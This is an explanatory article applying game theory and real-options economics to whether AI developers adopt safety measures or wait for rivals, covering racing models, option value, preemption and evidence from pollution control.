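# Strategic waiting and first-mover incentives in adopting AI safety measures

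## The choice between adopting a safety measure and waiting

In the study of AI safety, strategic waiting, or holding out, means postponing a safety measure in the hope or expectation that competitors will adopt it first. Companies that build advanced AI systems can lower the risk from those systems, for example by testing them for longer, guarding them better or developing them more slowly. Each of these measures takes money, time or computing power, or reduces performance. Adopting a measure means putting it into practice, not just announcing it. Researchers study the choice between adopting and waiting mostly with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

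Suppose two developers have each finished a model of about the same strength. Each can release now or spend another month testing whether its model stays within its instructions. If one tests while the other releases, the one that releases has a month to win customers before its rival's model is available. If both test, neither gets that extra month.

In September 2026, OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Its rival Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same day, according to 吕's *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (2026), though with cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic had previously kept for stronger models. Two months later, Anthropic delayed a frontier model by six weeks to work on new protections (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier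 model to address security*, 2026). So developers do sometimes accept the disadvantage of delaying alone, but whether they will in a given case depends partly on the safety measure.

### Three properties of a safety measure

Whether a developer adopts a safety measure or waits probably depends most on who gets the benefit. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that the market rewards a company for some of its care, since buyers avoid products they know to be unsafe and failures damage its reputation, but not for protecting outsiders. The paper's example is a brake fault in recalled Volkswagen cars, which endangers pedestrians as well as the people who bought the cars. A test that stops a coding assistant from deleting its users' files mostly benefits the developer that runs it. A measure that makes an AI system less likely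 to escape human control protects everybody, including rivals, so the developer that pays for it gets only part of the benefit.

Measures also differ in whether rivals can see them. Rivals can see a postponed launch, but they cannot see what share of its computing power a developer gives to safety research, so they cannot match that share even if they would gladly do so.

The choice also depends on whether the developer can undo the measure. A developer can restart a paused training run within days or drop a test from the next release, but it cannot take back a safety method it has published. A measure that is easy to undo is less risky for the first adopter, but rivals can also rely less on the adopter to keep it in place.

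### Two meanings of waiting

The literature uses "waiting" in two nearly opposite senses. One comes from investment theory, where waiting means delaying an irreversible commitment. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can take over most human cognitive work), starts from this theory. The more harm a mistake would do, the more valuable a delay is, but in the paper's model the fear that a rival will build AGI first outweighs this value. The players are postponing the building of a system, so waiting is the cautious choice.

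A developer that waits to adopt a safety measure goes without it for now. In the example of the extra month, the developer that delays its release has adopted the measure, while the developer that waits for its rival to test first is already selling its model. Both may want to learn more before committing, but only the first reduces the danger while it waits. An argument for waiting from investment theory therefore supports caution only if the developer is postponing a release, and when applied to a safety measure, the same mathematics can support going without it.

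### Four payoffs and three games

When two developers each choose to adopt a measure or hold out, each faces four possible outcomes. The table gives illustrative payoffs for three kinds of situation.

| Outcome for a developer | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game | One volunteer suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both adopt | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| It adopts alone | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| It holds out while the rival adopts | 7 | 5 | 4 |
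| Neither adopts | 5 | 3 | 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer gets a higher payoff by not adopting, whether its rival adopts (7 against 6) or not (5 against 3). In the only equilibrium, neither adopts, and each gets 5 instead of the 6 it would get if both adopted. In the coordination game, each developer does best by doing what its rival does. There are two equilibria, both adopting and neither adopting, and both developers prefer the first.

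The last column describes a case in which someone has to develop and publish a test for a dangerous capability. The test adds 4 to each developer's payoff, and doing the work subtracts 1 from the payoff of whoever does it. A developer will adopt, meaning do this work, only if it expects its rival to wait. In each equilibrium exactly one developer adopts, and each would prefer that the other did. If they can also choose how long to delay, the game becomes a war of attrition, in which waiting lowers both payoffs and each developer hopes the other will give in.

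The three games respond very differently to trust, the probability *p* that a developer assigns to its rival reciprocating. In the analysis of Askell and colleagues, adopting is rational if

If a developer expects its rival to adopt a safety measure with probability *p*, adopting the measure has a higher expected payoff for the developer than waiting when *p* × (both adopt) + (1 − *p*) × (adopt alone) > *p* × (hold out while the rival adopts) + (1 − *p*) × (neither adopts). Each phrase in parentheses stands for the developer's payoff in that outcome.

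With the table's numbers, no value of *p* satisfies this condition in the prisoner's dilemma. In the coordination game, the developer adopts if *p* is above two thirds. Where one volunteer suffices, it adopts only if *p* is below three quarters, so greater confidence that the rival will adopt can lead the developer to leave the work to the rival. Askell and colleagues noted this exception. Besides trust, they listed four changes to the payoffs that favour cooperation in the other cases: more value in adopting together, less loss from adopting alone, less gain from exploiting a rival that adopts, and a worse result if nobody adopts.

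The first two columns of the table can describe the same measure and the same rivals, with only the size of the danger changed, so assigning each kind of AI problem to its own game seems hasty. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built on game theory, does this by classifying races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, a coordination game like the one in the table.

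### How much danger it takes

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal publication 2016) presents an early model of such a race. Each team picks a level of safety between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner then causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level. If the teams do not know anyone's capability, capability varies over the same range as safety, and each team regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster, the paper's formula gives a 50% chance of disaster with two teams and an 80% chance with five. These results depend heavily on the assumption about rivals, because a team that is likely to lose has little reason to be careful if disaster is no worse than defeat.

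In later models, disaster can be worse than defeat. Abraham, Kavner and Moon's RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), models two countries choosing between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. In the terms used above, the baseline country adopts and the accelerating country holds out. The first country to reach AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the baseline country is first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*.

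Accelerating against a careful rival therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is the extra chance of being first multiplied by the value of being first. If this gain exceeds *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game. The first two columns of the table come from this model with *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = ¼, which give a gain of 2. The first column uses *c* = 1 and the second uses *c* = 3.

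So above a threshold of danger, here 2, a player adopts the measure if its rival does. In the RAND model, no value of *c* is large enough to make a player adopt regardless of what its rival does. A single accelerating country is enough to bring the full harm on both, so a country facing such a rival can't reduce the danger by holding back and would only lower its own chance of being first.

Abraham and colleagues also looked at countries that pick a pace and keep to it each round until AGI arrives. Caution can then be sustained with a smaller *c*, but only if careful development earns more before AGI than accelerating against a careful rival. With the numbers in the first column and a 90% chance that a round passes without AGI, an advantage of a little over 0.11 per round is enough. If the faster developer earns more before AGI, which seems at least as likely in a commercial market, the extra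 rounds make caution harder to sustain.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) derives both thresholds from a model in which two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each race or pause on the way to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually every economically relevant field. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a state that wins while pausing has none. Since a pausing state can still win, "pausing" here is closer to slow development with every precaution. The model expresses the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

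When two equally capable states compete in a winner-takes-all contest, with the paper's lower setting for technological uncertainty, each wins half the time if both race or both pause. A state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning to 82% and creates a 12% risk of catastrophe. By the paper's formulas, racing is then worthwhile unless a catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the rival races, pausing cuts a state's chance of winning from 50% to 18% but lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to 12%, because the racing rival will usually win. Pausing is then worthwhile only if a catastrophe is more than about 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between these two thresholds, the states are in a coordination game, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust.

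These figures are sensitive to the assumed level of uncertainty. If it doubles, skimping on safety produces a smaller lead, and the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 2.2.

They also move apart when one state is ahead. Consider a frontrunner that would win 88% of the time against an equally careful rival. It has little to gain from speed, so it pauses whatever the laggard does once a catastrophe is 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. The laggard has little chance of winning without cutting corners, so it races against a pausing frontrunner until that ratio reaches 3.6. Between these two ratios only the frontrunner pauses, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. Above 3.6 the laggard pauses too, even though the ratio is still far below the laggard's own upper threshold of about 16. One player with enough reason to adopt a safety measure whatever its rival does can be enough to get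 the rival to adopt it too.

Both models are very simple. Two players choose simultaneously, and only once except in RAND's version with rounds. They agree on how large the danger is. In the RAND model, AGI is certain to arrive and exactly one country builds it. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the race ends with the first success, and the 15% is a judgement based on expert surveys. The players in both models are states. Abraham and colleagues assumed that governments steer their companies, which leaves out rivalry between companies in the same country. A state may also count its citizens' deaths as a loss many times larger than the prize, but a company concerned only with profit cannot lose more than it owns. Askell and colleagues expected this cap to make companies give too little weight to the worst outcomes.

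### The thresholds for companies

The two thresholds reappear when the players are companies. The models of companies follow events through time and use two more concepts. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. For example, a hazard rate of 1% a month adds up to a probability of about 11% over a year. Discounting means giving a payoff less weight the later it comes.

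*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time and can resume after a pause. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate *g*, expressed as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face the hazard of a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Keeping pace with safety can be an equilibrium if the effective hazard of racing is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), while constant racing remains an equilibrium until that hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Either outcome is possible between the thresholds, and the width of this range, (1 − *g*)β, increases with the harm a rival's progress does.

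Two players can both have an incentive to play unsafe, even though both would do better playing safe, when the danger is not shared. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player that plays unsafe throughout risks losing everything it has earned, but not its rival's earnings. Once this risk passes about 13%, both players do better if they both play safe than if they both play unsafe. However, both playing safe is an equilibrium only above 51.5%, and both playing unsafe remains one up to 92.1%.

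Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculated how far cumulative hazard (the hazard rates added up over time) would have to fall for one of three competing labs to accept a month of slower capability research. Under a rule that binds every lab, a 0.25% fall is enough, because the labs lose only a month's discounting. A lab that decides for itself counts only its own third of the hazard that its speed adds, so it needs a 0.75% fall. If arriving earlier also improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, the required fall is 8.3%. That last figure depends on the assumed strength of the contest, which Gan set so that racing labs would put half of their computing power into research. The threefold rise from 0.25% to 0.75% follows from three labs sharing the same hazard and does not depend on that assumption.

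## How uncertainty makes waiting valuable to a single developer

Even a developer without rivals can have a reason to postpone a safety measure that is worth its cost on average. The developer doesn't yet know how much the measure will be worth, and it can't get the money back once it's spent. Economists treat this decision as a real option, by analogy with a financial option, the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Option value is the gain from keeping an irreversible choice open until more is known.

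### A measure that may not be worth its cost

Suppose a safety measure costs a developer 100, which it cannot recover. The measure is equally likely to be worth 180 or 40 to the developer, which will learn the value after one period. The average value is 110, so adopting now brings an expected gain of 10. If the developer waits, it will adopt only if the measure is worth 180. It then gains 80 half the time and nothing otherwise, which averages 40 without discounting. The option value is the difference, 30.

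The entire gain from waiting comes from avoiding the bad outcome, which happens half the time and in which a developer that adopts now loses 60. If the good outcome were 300 instead of 180, adopting now would bring 70 on average and waiting 100, so the difference would still be 30. Expecting a measure to achieve more if it works is therefore not a reason to adopt it sooner.

Waiting allows harm that the measure would have prevented. If the developer expects to bear more than 30 of that harm, it should adopt now. The threshold is lower if the developer might learn nothing before it has to decide. With an even chance of learning in time, waiting brings 25 on average instead of 40, so the developer should adopt now if it expects to bear more than 15 of harm.

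These figures include only the developer's own gains and losses. Suppose the public gets twice as much benefit from the measure as the developer does. The measure is then worth either 540 or 120 to both together, which is more than it costs in either case. Society therefore gains nothing by waiting for more information, but the option to wait is still worth 30 to the developer, which has to pay for the measure.

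*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) works through a similar case with discounting. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and from next year the price will be either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At a discount rate of 10%, building now has an expected net value of $300, so under the usual textbook rule the owner would build. Waiting a year has an expected net value of $386, even though the owner forgoes the first year's sales. Building at once is better only if the factory costs less than $642 or, at the original cost, if the chance of the higher price is above 88%.

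### How far the value must exceed the cost

News about a project usually keeps arriving. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out when to invest in a project whose value keeps changing, and Dixit and Pindyck's book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) sets out the wider theory. The value *V* follows geometric Brownian motion, meaning it changes by a random percentage in each short interval, with a constant average and spread, independent of past changes. The cost *I* is fixed and sunk, and the opportunity never expires.

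The best plan is to wait until *V* reaches some threshold and then invest. In their earlier working paper, McDonald and Siegel (1982) found this threshold by comparing all the possible ones. An investor who picks the threshold *C* gains *C* − *I* on the day *V* first reaches it. That day is uncertain, and discounting reduces each unit received then to an average of (*V*/*C*)ᵇ today, where *b* is a number above 1. The plan is therefore worth (*C* − *I*)(*V*/*C*)ᵇ. A higher threshold brings a larger gain but a longer wait, and the product is greatest at

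*V*∗ = *I* × *b*/(*b* − 1)

where

*b* = ½ − (*r* − δ)/σ² + √{[(*r* − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2*r*/σ²}

Here *r* is the discount rate and σ is the volatility, the standard deviation of the yearly percentage changes in *V*. The payout rate δ is the fraction of *V* that the investor forgoes each year by waiting. For a safety measure, the loss is mainly the harm that the measure would have prevented that year.

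With *r* and δ both at 4% and a volatility of 20%, *b* is 2, so the developer adopts the measure only once it is worth twice its cost. Suppose it costs 100 and is now worth 150. Adopting now yields 50. Waiting until it is worth 200 yields 100 × (150/200)², or about 56, and waiting until it is worth 250 yields 54. At a volatility of 40%, *b* falls to about 1.37 and the threshold rises to about 3.7 times the cost.

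The payout rate matters at least as much as the volatility. The table gives the threshold as a multiple of the cost, with the discount rate still at 4%.

| Payout rate | 20% volatility | 40% volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 8% | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1.04 | 1.17 |

A filter against a kind of misuse that is already happening probably belongs near the bottom of the table, because most of its benefit comes within a year or two. If so, uncertainty is a poor reason to delay it. Work on controlling much stronger future systems may bring little benefit today, so the formula implies a much longer wait, provided the developer can still finish the work in time.

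Waiting also becomes less attractive if the opportunity might disappear. McDonald and Siegel considered a project whose value can suddenly drop to zero, for example because another company brings out a better product. This risk affects the threshold in the same way as adding the event's hazard rate to the discount rate. For a safety measure, the event could be the disaster it was meant to prevent. If *V* is otherwise expected to stay level, with a volatility of 20%, a hazard rate of 8% a year lowers the threshold from 2 to 1.5 times the cost.

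I would not read these multiples as estimates for AI. Knowledge about AI risk arrives in jumps, such as after an incident or a surprising test result, while the formula assumes it arrives steadily. Safety measures also have no market price from which to estimate the volatility of their value. Pindyck pointed out that without a traded asset whose price moves with the project, theory does not determine the correct discount rate.

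### What a developer can learn by waiting

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, stressed that the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. For a safety measure, the most obvious unknown is the size of the risk. Some evidence about it, such as academic research, arrives whether or not the developer adopts the measure, but other evidence comes only with adoption. For example, a developer that doesn't monitor what its model does inside the company will not find out how often the model misbehaves there, however long it waits.

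The cost of the technique is also uncertain and may fall. Suppose a measure is certain to be worth 110 and costs 100 today, but next period will cost either 100 or 60 with equal chance. Adopting now brings 10, while waiting brings 30 on average. When value and cost both vary, the decision in McDonald and Siegel's model depends on the ratio between them. If stronger models make a test both more valuable and more expensive, the ratio changes less and there is less to gain from waiting. If the technique gets cheaper only through use, a developer on its own gains nothing by waiting for the cost to fall.

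Uncertainty about future law can also make waiting valuable. A developer that sets up its own audit system may have to rebuild it if a legislature settles on different requirements, or may find that no law requires one. Pindyck concluded that governments that want more investment may achieve more with stable and credible policy than with tax incentives. The prospect of a law can also push developers to adopt early, but that is a separate effect that acts on the whole industry.

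None of these unknowns gives the developer much reason to wait if it can undo the measure cheaply. Suppose the developer in the first example can drop the measure and recover 80 of the 100 it paid. If the measure turns out to be worth only 40, the developer loses 20 instead of 60, and the option value falls from 30 to 10. With a full refund, the option value is zero, as McDonald and Siegel also noted. Under the rule Davis and Cairns (2015) give in *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"*, an investor should start a completely reversible project once its net cash flow covers the opportunity cost of the investment. A developer that can move computing power back from safety research next month only has to consider whether this month's work is worth this month's cost. It has more reason to wait before rebuilding a data centre to keep out spies, because that is harder to undo.

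### Evidence from pollution control

Coal-fired power plants offer a test of whether companies behave this way. A plant can cut its sulphur dioxide emissions by installing a scrubber or by buying coal with less sulphur. A scrubber is cheap to run but has a large sunk cost, while low-sulphur coal costs more per tonne but the plant can stop buying it. In 2005 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced the Clean Air Interstate Rule. From 2010, plants in the eastern states it covered would have to surrender two emission permits instead of one for each ton of sulphur dioxide. Florida, Minnesota and Texas sued to be excluded. In December 2008 the court excluded Minnesota but kept the other two in.

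Dorsey (2017), in *Waiting on the Courts*, compared coal units in these three states with units elsewhere under the rule and units outside it, before and after the announcement. Among units that had no scrubber in 2004, those in the three states were 12 percentage points less likely to have one by 2009 than other units under the rule. Their plants seem to have switched to cleaner coal instead, although that result is statistically weak. In 2010, units in Florida and Texas became more likely than the others to install scrubbers. In the published version, *Waiting for the Courts* (2019), Dorsey estimated that plants less certain of being regulated reduced pollution 13% less on average, and the delays raised compliance costs by $124 million.

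Some plants benefited from waiting. According to the working paper, Minnesota's plants saved an estimated $81 million by not buying scrubbers for a rule that never applied to them.

The lawsuit made regulation less likely as well as uncertain, so the 12 points do not measure option value alone. A plant that ignored option value and compared average benefits with costs would also have bought fewer scrubbers before the ruling and more after it. The effect on emissions was only about a third as large at plants with regulated prices as at plants selling in competitive markets, which fits the option explanation better. Plants with regulated prices could often pass the cost of a scrubber on to their customers, and a plant that expects to recover its costs has less to gain from waiting, though it may also pay less attention to costs in general.

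Löfgren, Millock and Nauges (2008), in *The effect of uncertainty on pollution abatement investments*, estimated hurdle rates using data on Swedish firms' sulphur dioxide emissions from 2000 to 2003, with the future price of polluting fuel as the main uncertainty. In option models, the hurdle rate is the multiple of its cost that an investment must be worth before a firm makes it. The estimates were 2.7 to 3.1 in pulp and paper and 3.4 to 3.6 in energy and heating. These are close to what the formula gives for high volatility, but the method assumes the option model, so a high estimate might partly reflect other reasons for holding back, such as firms being unable to borrow.

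### When the harm cannot be undone

Environmental economists used the same reasoning to argue for precaution. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict an activity somewhat if it may do irreversible damage. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result that year. They studied the development of natural land, which an owner can preserve now and develop later but cannot restore once it is developed.

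For an AI developer, the corresponding act is publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because it cannot recall copies that others have made. Suppose publishing now brings 10 in the first period. In the second, having the weights in public is equally likely to be worth 50 or −40, and keeping them private is worth 0. Publishing now is therefore worth 10 + 5 = 15 on average. If the developer waits, it will learn which value is correct before deciding, and will publish only if it is 50. Waiting is therefore worth 25 on average and is the better choice. A developer that planned using only the average would value waiting at 5, the average gain from publishing in the second period, and so would publish now.

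The difference between 25 and 5 is the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In Fisher's notation, it is the expected value of the better choice minus the value of the choice that is better on average:

E[max(*publish*, *keep private*)] − max(E[*publish*], E[*keep private*])

The value of the information a developer gains by waiting is never negative, because the developer can always ignore that information. Fisher proved that the option value in Dixit and Pindyck's theory has the same form.

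McDonald and Siegel's working paper opens with the example of a canal through Everglades National Park. Building the canal is both the sunk investment and the irreversible harm, so uncertainty about either is a reason to wait, and the two traditions agree. They conflict over a scrubber or a safety measure, because there the investment prevents the harm. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, described this conflict for climate policy. Money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered if warming turns out to be mild, which favours waiting. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for many years, which favours acting now. Both effects grow with the uncertainty and with the speed at which it resolves, so uncertainty alone does not favour either waiting or acting.

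The first example can show which effect wins. Let *q* be the chance that the danger is serious, *D* the lasting damage done during the wait if it is, and *S* what the developer loses by having adopted if the danger turns out to be mild. If the wait settles the question, adopting now is better when

*q* × *D* > (1 − *q*) × *S*

With the original numbers, *q* is one half and *S* is 60, so *D* has to exceed 60, which corresponds to the expected harm of 30 found earlier. If the chance of serious danger is only 1%, *D* has to exceed 5,940, or about 59 times the cost of the measure. If the developer can also recover 90 of the 100 by dropping the measure, *S* is 10 and *D* only has to exceed 990. The case for precaution is therefore strongest when the measure is cheap to undo and the possible damage is very large and permanent. Pindyck added that the damage may stay slight up to some unknown level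 and then become catastrophic, which also favours acting earlier, but he knew of no easy formula for how much earlier.

A private developer bears only part of the total damage *D*. If the chance of serious danger is 1% and the developer bears a tenth of the damage, it adopts the safety measure only if *D* exceeds 59,400, which puts its own share above 5,940. A company worth less than 5,940 will wait however large *D* might be, because it can't lose more than it is worth.

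## The gains and losses from moving first

A developer without a rival loses only time by waiting for information. Once a rival can release a similar system, a developer that waits may also lose the market. Acting early to stop a rival from acting first is called preemption, and the incentive to do so weighs against the option value of waiting.

### How the advantage disappears

Suppose two developers are working on the same kind of system. Whichever releases first, after *t* months of work, gains 12*t* − *t*², because more work improves the system but also postpones sales. The other releases later and gains 20. A developer without a rival would release after six months and gain 36.

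With two developers, neither can count on waiting that long. If one expects the other to release at six months, it does better to release at five, which brings 35 instead of 20. The other then prefers four months, which brings 32, and the release date keeps moving earlier until two months, when releasing first brings 20, the same as releasing second. One developer therefore releases after two months and the other follows later. The first-mover advantage, which would have been 16 at six months, has brought the release forward by four months and left neither developer better off.

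*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) showed that the threat of preemption makes the payoffs of two firms equal. The result does not hold in general for more than two firms, and more than two firms are developing frontier AI.

They also found that both firms may move late, and together, if preempting the other gains them little. In the example, suppose each developer would gain 38 if both released after eight months. Releasing first never gains a developer more than 36, so neither has a reason to go early as long as each expects the other to wait. If a joint release gained each developer only 30, each would want to release first.

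### When uncertainty restores delay

Preemption can also destroy option value. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) points out that if the first to invest gets everything, two identical firms will invest as soon as the project is worth slightly more than it costs, even though the future is no less uncertain. *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?* (Mason and Weeds, 2003) found that preemption can even speed up investment when the firms' investments also affect each other's returns.

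In Weeds's main model, a firm pays a sunk cost to start a research project, which then succeeds at a constant hazard rate, so the firm that invests first doesn't win immediately. The first firm to succeed gets a patent, whose value fluctuates in the meantime. With discount and payout rates of 4%, a volatility of 20% and a hazard rate of 20% a year, a lone firm would start once the patent was worth 2.4 times the cost of the project. If it ignored the option value of waiting, it would start at 1.2 times the cost.

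When there is a second firm, whoever starts first is the only one that can succeed for a while, which is a reason to hurry. But starting also makes waiting more dangerous for the other firm, which then starts sooner than it otherwise would. The first firm's lead may be so short that it prefers not to start a race. Weeds compares this to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone tries to break away near the end.

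Depending on the parameter values, either one firm starts early and the other follows, or both hold back and can start even later than a firm with no rival. According to the summary of Weeds's results in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, high enough volatility and uncertainty about discovery favour waiting by both firms. Two cooperating firms would start one project before the other, and the first would start earlier than it does when rivals hold back together.

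For AI, this kind of waiting is cautious because the firms are postponing research into a more capable system. But it probably requires that no firm has started racing to build that system. It seems to be a better description of a dangerous capability that no developer is trying to build yet than of the general competition for stronger models.

### Testing a system or learning from a rival's release

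Neither model lets a firm find out whether its product is safe. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that can find out, either by testing or by watching what happens after a release.

The model has two firms and two periods. Each firm has a system that is unsafe with probability λ. A firm that has the market to itself earns a profit of 1 per period from a safe system, while an unsafe system costs its firm a liability of *L* in the period of release. Releasing a system in the first period reveals to both firms whether it is safe, and the firm that released it can withdraw it if it is unsafe. A firm that waits runs a private test instead, which catches an unsafe system with probability β and never flags a safe one. The two systems' risks are correlated because developers build their systems in similar ways.

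Firms that release at the same time split the market equally. If one releases a safe system in the first period and the other joins in the second, the early firm keeps a share *k* greater than half. Choi and colleagues give several reasons for this advantage. Users supply data that improves the system, a developer with better models can use them to build the next ones, and customers find it hard to switch from an assistant that has learned their habits. They also cite doubts about the advantage from user data, since rivals may have similar data and adding more may soon stop helping.

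A test has to be fairly good to affect a firm's decision. If both periods count equally, a firm without a rival ignores a test that catches fewer than half of unsafe systems, and either releases its system at once or never releases it.

An immediate release loses money on average in the first period when the risk λ is above 1/(1 + *L*). This threshold is 50% if the liability equals the profit from a safe system, and 10% if the liability is nine times the profit. Below the threshold, both firms release at once and would do the same if they could coordinate, so the interesting cases are those above it.

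The table applies the paper's formulas to two firms whose systems are either both safe or both unsafe. A safe system earns 1,000 per period, the liability is also 1,000, and a firm that releases early keeps 80% of the market.

| Expected gain for a firm | 55% risk, perfect test | 63% risk, test catches 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Both release now | 175 | 55 |
| It releases while the rival waits | 260 | 36 |
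| It waits while the rival releases | 90 | 74 |
| Both wait and test | 225 | 47 |

At 55% risk, each firm does better by releasing now, whatever its rival does. A firm that releases alone expects to lose 100 in the first period, but it gains a 45% chance, worth 360, of holding 80% of the market in the second. Both firms therefore release and get 175 each, though they would get 225 each if both waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

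At 63% risk with the weaker test, a firm does better by waiting, whatever its rival does. If the rival releases, the waiting firm learns whether its own system is safe without releasing it, and this is worth more than the market share it loses. So neither firm releases, and each gets 47 instead of the 55 it would get if both released. This is also a prisoner's dilemma, but here the cooperative choice is to release.

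Between these outcomes, the firms can face a coordination game, in which each does best by matching its rival. At 60% risk with a perfect test, a firm gets 100 by releasing and 80 by waiting if its rival releases, but 120 by releasing and 200 by waiting if its rival waits. Choi and colleagues attribute the worse equilibrium, in which both release, to the fear of missing out.

Competition can lead firms to release too early or to wait too long, depending on the risk. With the same profit, liability and market share as in the table, a race to the bottom can occur up to a risk of about 62%, because the expected loss from an early release is still small and there is a good chance that both systems are safe, which is when being first is profitable. Between about 62% and 73%, the expected loss is too large for firms to release early just to be first. If testing is weak, an experiment in the market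 would still benefit the two firms together, but each prefers that the other conduct it. Above 73%, early release isn't worthwhile even for the two firms together, so both wait, as they would if they coordinated.

The three ranges show which mistake is possible at some quality of testing and some degree of similarity, so two particular firms would not necessarily pass through all three as their systems became more dangerous. If testing quality and similarity stay fixed, the firms' joint gain from an early release only falls as risk rises. Once the firms would be jointly better off if both waited, more risk cannot make waiting a mistake. They could therefore move from releasing too early to experimenting too little only if something else also changed, such as tests becoming less reliable for more capable systems.

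Similarity between the two firms' systems makes a race to the bottom more likely. A lead is valuable only if the rival will have a safe system to offer later, and when one system turns out safe, a similar one is more likely to be safe too. In the first column, the expected gain from being first is 135, which outweighs the first-period loss of 100. If the two risks were independent, the gain would be only 61, and both firms waiting would also be an equilibrium.

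"Too little experimentation" is judged by the firms' profits. If the damage to the public from an unsafe system is large enough and the two periods count equally, society is best off when neither firm releases early. The outcome in the second column would then be good for everyone except the firms.

Some of the model's assumptions fit a catastrophe poorly. It assumes that a firm with half the market bears half the liability, so a firm faces less liability for releasing its system if a rival has released one too. But a system that escapes human control could do as much harm with half as many customers. The model also assumes that the firm can withdraw a dangerous system after one period and, most importantly, that a firm that waits suffers nothing if its rival's system fails.

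### A catastrophe that both would suffer

David Tan, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes the opposite assumption, that a failure harms the player that waited as much as the one that released. The model is mainly about states racing to AGI. Releasing costs *I*, and the system is safe with probability π. A safe system is worth *V*, of which the second player gets a share *S*. An unsafe one costs each player *D*. The expected payoffs are

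Releasing first: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Coming second: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected loss, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines. It cancels when a player compares them, so releasing first is better whenever

*V* > *I* / [(1 − 2*S*)π]

A player that asked only whether releasing was better than nothing would have to count the loss. It would release only if

*V* > [*I* + (1 − π)*D*] / [(1 − *S*)π]

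The table below shows the thresholds for a cost of 1, a safety probability of 0.8 and no prize for second place. The last column counts both players' losses.

| Loss from a catastrophe | Release threshold in the race | One player breaks even | Both together break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| 40 | 1.25 | 11.25 | 21.25 |

Suppose the system would be worth 2 and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 10 for each player. Releasing first brings an expected loss of 1.4, while coming second brings a loss of 2, so both players want to release even though each expects a loss from doing so. Tan calls the range of system values where this happens the suicide region. Here it runs from 1.25 to 3.75, and a larger catastrophe raises the upper limit to 11.25 without making either player more careful.

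The result depends heavily on the second player's share of the value. If that share were 40%, the release threshold would rise from 1.25 to 6.25, which is also the value at which both players together break even when the loss is 10. Tan assumes the share is close to zero because the first state to control AGI would dominate the others. That assumption is much harder to defend for companies whose models reach the market a few weeks apart, because they usually share the customers.

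### Whether the rival will release anyway

The loss cancels because coming second means the rival has already released. The comparison leaves out the possibility that both wait, as Tan's own contrast with nuclear deterrence shows. If a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, the expected damage from war counts in full, and a larger *D* makes a first strike less attractive.

The premise can be relaxed by letting *r* be the chance that the rival releases if the player waits. Suppose that nobody gains or loses anything if neither releases, and that second place is still worth nothing. Releasing is then better than waiting if

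π*V* − *I* > (1 − *r*)(1 − π)*D*

The loss disappears only if *r* is exactly 1. The next table uses the same cost and safety probability as before.

| Chance that the rival releases | Release threshold, loss of 10 | Release threshold, loss of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| 0% | 3.75 | 11.25 |

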